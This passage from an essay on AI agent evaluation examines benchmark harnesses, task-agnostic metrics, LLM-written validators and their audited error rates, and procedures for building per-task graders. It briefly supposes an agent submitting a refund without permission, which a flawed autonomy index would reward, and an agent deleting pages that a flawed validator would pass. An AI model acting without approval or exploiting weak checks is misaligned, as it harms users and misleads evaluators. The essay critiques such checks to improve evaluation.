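| 1 | Testing a model's skills with written questions | GSM8K, a set of maths problems |
| 2 | Testing an agent in one kind of environment | τ-bench, AppWorld, WebArena |
| 3 | Running several benchmarks from one harness, with a separate agent setup for each | HAL |
| 4 | Running one agent in many environments through a fixed interface | BrowserGym, Harbor |
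| 5 | Running any agent in any environment through its own interface | None when the essay appeared |

The essay proposes reaching the fifth level through a "meta-protocol", a common way to describe tasks, actions, observations and the end of a run. This addresses the interface problem, but all five levels concern which agents can run where, and none requires a common validator. At the fifth level, one agent could attempt the flight, the invoice and the refund without modification, and each task could still have its own validator.

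Benchmarks that share a harness can still grade differently. RealClawBench, WildClawBench and ShellBench all run agents in OpenClaw, but RealClawBench uses only code to decide whether a run passes, WildClawBench gives partial credit, and ShellBench relies mainly on an LLM judge. Identical work by the same agent could therefore receive three different scores.

AlShikh, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents*, take another approach and propose eleven measures meant to apply to any task. The main one is the goal completion rate, which amounts to

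$$\text{GCR} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i$$

where N is the number of tasks and V_i is 1 if the agent completed task i and 0 otherwise. The formula applies to any set of tasks, but their appendix says that domain experts determine each V_i from success criteria "specific to each domain and task type". The measure of tool use is no more independent, because three experts must first mark the best sequence of tools for every task.

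A measure that needs no definition of success can reward the wrong behaviour. The autonomy index is one minus the ratio of human interventions to steps, and the interventions to be logged include approvals. If approvals count, an agent that takes ten steps to process a refund and asks once before submitting it scores 0.9, while one that takes ten steps and submits it without permission scores 1.0.

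AlShikh and colleagues tested the measures on 3,000 simulated task outcomes, not on runs by real agents. They set a typical performance for each type of agent and then generated random results around it. Their finding that a hybrid agent did best, with an 88.8% completion rate, therefore mainly reflects the numbers they chose and can't show that the measures work on real tasks.

### Validators written by language models

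If every task needs its own validator, a language model could write it. Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALECUA*, did this to produce training tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer:

1. One model reads documents about an application, works with a live copy of it, and proposes a task together with code to grade the result.
2. A second model reviews whether the instruction is clear and the code's logic is sound.
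3. A third tries the task in the live copy to see whether the goal is reachable and the code grades the outcome correctly.
4. The software combines the two reports and decides whether to send the task back for another round.

An accepted task took less than four minutes on average and cost about a dollar, so the labour of writing separate validators may soon matter much less. With all the review steps in place, 94.5% of the generated validators ran without failing. Removing the model that reviews the logic lowered that share to 62.3%.

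A validator that executes successfully can still produce wrong verdicts. Experts checked 160 runs, ten in each of 16 applications, and agreed with the generated validators on 82.5% of them. The error counts below come from the published audit.

| Applications | Agreement | Failed runs passed | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday software (OSWorld) | 78% | 9 of 18 | 13 of 82 |
| Scientific software (ScienceBoard) | 90% | 2 of 25 | 4 of 35 |
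| All | 82.5% | 11 of 43 (26%) | 17 of 117 (15%) |

The experts judged 73% of the runs successful, so a validator that passed every run would have agreed with them almost as often as the actual validators did. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.57. On everyday software, the validators passed 9 of the 18 failed runs (Wilson interval 29% to 71%). By comparison, Cui and colleagues found no false positives when they audited OSWorld-Verified's scripts on another agent's runs.

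The 26% false positive rate can't apply to every agent. A weak model, Qwen3-VL-8B, passed only 12.6% of a separate set of 150 generated tasks. If the validators had wrongly passed 26% of its failures, it would have scored at least 26%. Its failures were probably easier to recognise.

One published validator, written by a model, shows how such errors can arise. The agent's task is to apply a style to all the text in an office document. The code collects the style of every piece of text in the final file and passes the run if it finds only the requested one. It would also pass an agent that deleted every page but one and restyled what was left, because it checks for the requested change but not for damage to the document.

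Imperfect validators can still be good enough for training, as long as good runs earn more reward than bad ones on average. A model trained on these tasks improved from 41.8% to 68.7% on OSWorld, which grades runs with its own scripts. A benchmark needs lower or well-measured error rates, because each wrong verdict counts toward the score.

### What makes real requests checkable

The pipeline in *SCALECUA* produced over 24,000 tasks and kept nearly 3,000 for the final training set. Lv, Liu and colleagues don't break down the rejections by reason. Difficulty may explain some of them, because an agent learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails.

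RealClawBench began with sessions in which employees of one organisation used OpenClaw for their ordinary work, such as fixing code or extracting data.

| Stage | Remaining | Main reasons for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with tools | 76,155 | |
| After cleaning | 40,713 | Automatic messages and system templates |
| High-quality pool | 6,995 | Unclear intent, secrets, duplicates, greetings |
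| Checkable pool | 5,260 | No final state that code could verify |
| Candidate tasks | 414 | Sampling, and construction of the task and its checks |
| Released tasks | 281 | Ambiguous, unstable or impossible to reproduce |

Only 0.4% of the sessions with tools became released tasks, though most of the others dropped out for reasons unrelated to grading. A quarter of the high-quality pool had no result that code could check, which is the clearest evidence of a grading problem. Human reviewers then rejected almost a third of the candidates, partly because the requests were still ambiguous.

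Lv, Li and colleagues also rewrote each request they kept so that it made sense without the earlier conversation, and removed private details. If a task used a private service, they built a substitute or dropped the task. They also dropped tasks that called for subjective or aesthetic judgement. For a task about making an animated educational video, for example, the code checks that the script is in the right place, has valid syntax and contains the required scenes, but not whether the animation is good.

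These changes make grading possible, but they remove part of what made the original work difficult. An agent that receives a complete instruction doesn't have to work out what "fix it like last time" means. Weyuker described a similar compromise in software testing, where testers without an oracle may use simple inputs whose answers they know. The program can then pass every test but fail on the complicated inputs people need it for.

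To show that the benchmark still resembles real use, Lv, Li and colleagues compared the released tasks with the original sessions. The mix of task types, number of user messages and tool use had changed very little. But a category can keep its share of the benchmark while losing all its vague or subjective requests, and none of these measures would detect that. They also report that the benchmark's instructions are more explicit about files, limits and expected results than those in other benchmarks. They measured this on the rewritten text, so the result doesn't show that the employees were equally explicit.

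The rules can also be stricter than a user would be. In one task, the agent had to stop a program from revealing access tokens in an error message. Some agents fixed this but failed the task because they didn't print a required confirmation. A user worried about the tokens would probably have been satisfied with the fix. The study used human labels to check the two LLM judges but not the code that produces the leaderboard, so the code's error rates are unknown.

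### A general procedure for local validators

Researchers who look for a general validator arguably have the wrong aim. Software testing has no universal oracle either, but it has general methods for building and checking tests. Evaluators could likewise use one procedure to build a validator for each task and test it before trusting its scores. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist already provides part of such a procedure, and RealClawBench shows that the building stage can be reused. RealClawBench applied the same steps to 11,638 later sessions and obtained 34 new tasks without changing the rules.

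Tian and colleagues developed the checking stage further. For each criterion, they use code if an explicit rule or reference value can settle it. Otherwise, two LLM judges grade it independently and an expert reviews any substantial disagreement. The procedure also checks the evaluation itself, in four ways:

| Check | What it looks for | Records that failed at first |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The right task, run, criteria and reference | 0 of 186 |
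| Reference | Reliable reference information for the right period | 35 of 186 (18.8%) |
| Evidence | A complete final answer and record of the run | 28 of 186 (15.1%) |
| Grading | Complete scores that follow the rules and match their stated reasons | 90 of 186 (48.4%) |

The first three checks happen before grading. If one fails, the evaluator withholds the score until someone examines the problem, so a missing file doesn't look like a bad answer. Tian and colleagues resolved all the failures before accepting the results.

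Expert corrections cut the second-placed agent's lead over the third by more than half, from 1.8 points in the raw scores to 0.8 on a 100-point scale.

The procedure still takes a lot of work. Of the 484 assessments made by two judges, 236 (48.8%) needed further examination. The procedure also checks whether graders followed the rules, which doesn't guarantee that their verdicts were right, because two judges can apply an incomplete rubric consistently and agree on the wrong answer.

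A general validator and a general procedure can also overlap. The Universal Verifier writes a rubric for each request and then applies it, so it too builds a local validator each time. In practice, the difference is whether anyone supplies missing information or tests the rubric before it affects a score. An unreviewed rubric may be adequate for a low-stakes flight search, but for refunds it would be worth the extra work to supply the shop's policy and test the rubric on some deliberately faulty runs.

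A procedure of this kind counts as general if it produces accurate validators for tasks its designers hadn't seen, which evaluators can measure with human labels. The audit in *SCALECUA* is an early example. Agreement with experts ranged from 60% for tasks on operating-system settings to 100% for two of the scientific programs. With only ten runs per application, much of that range could be due to chance, so a larger audit is needed to establish where the procedure works.
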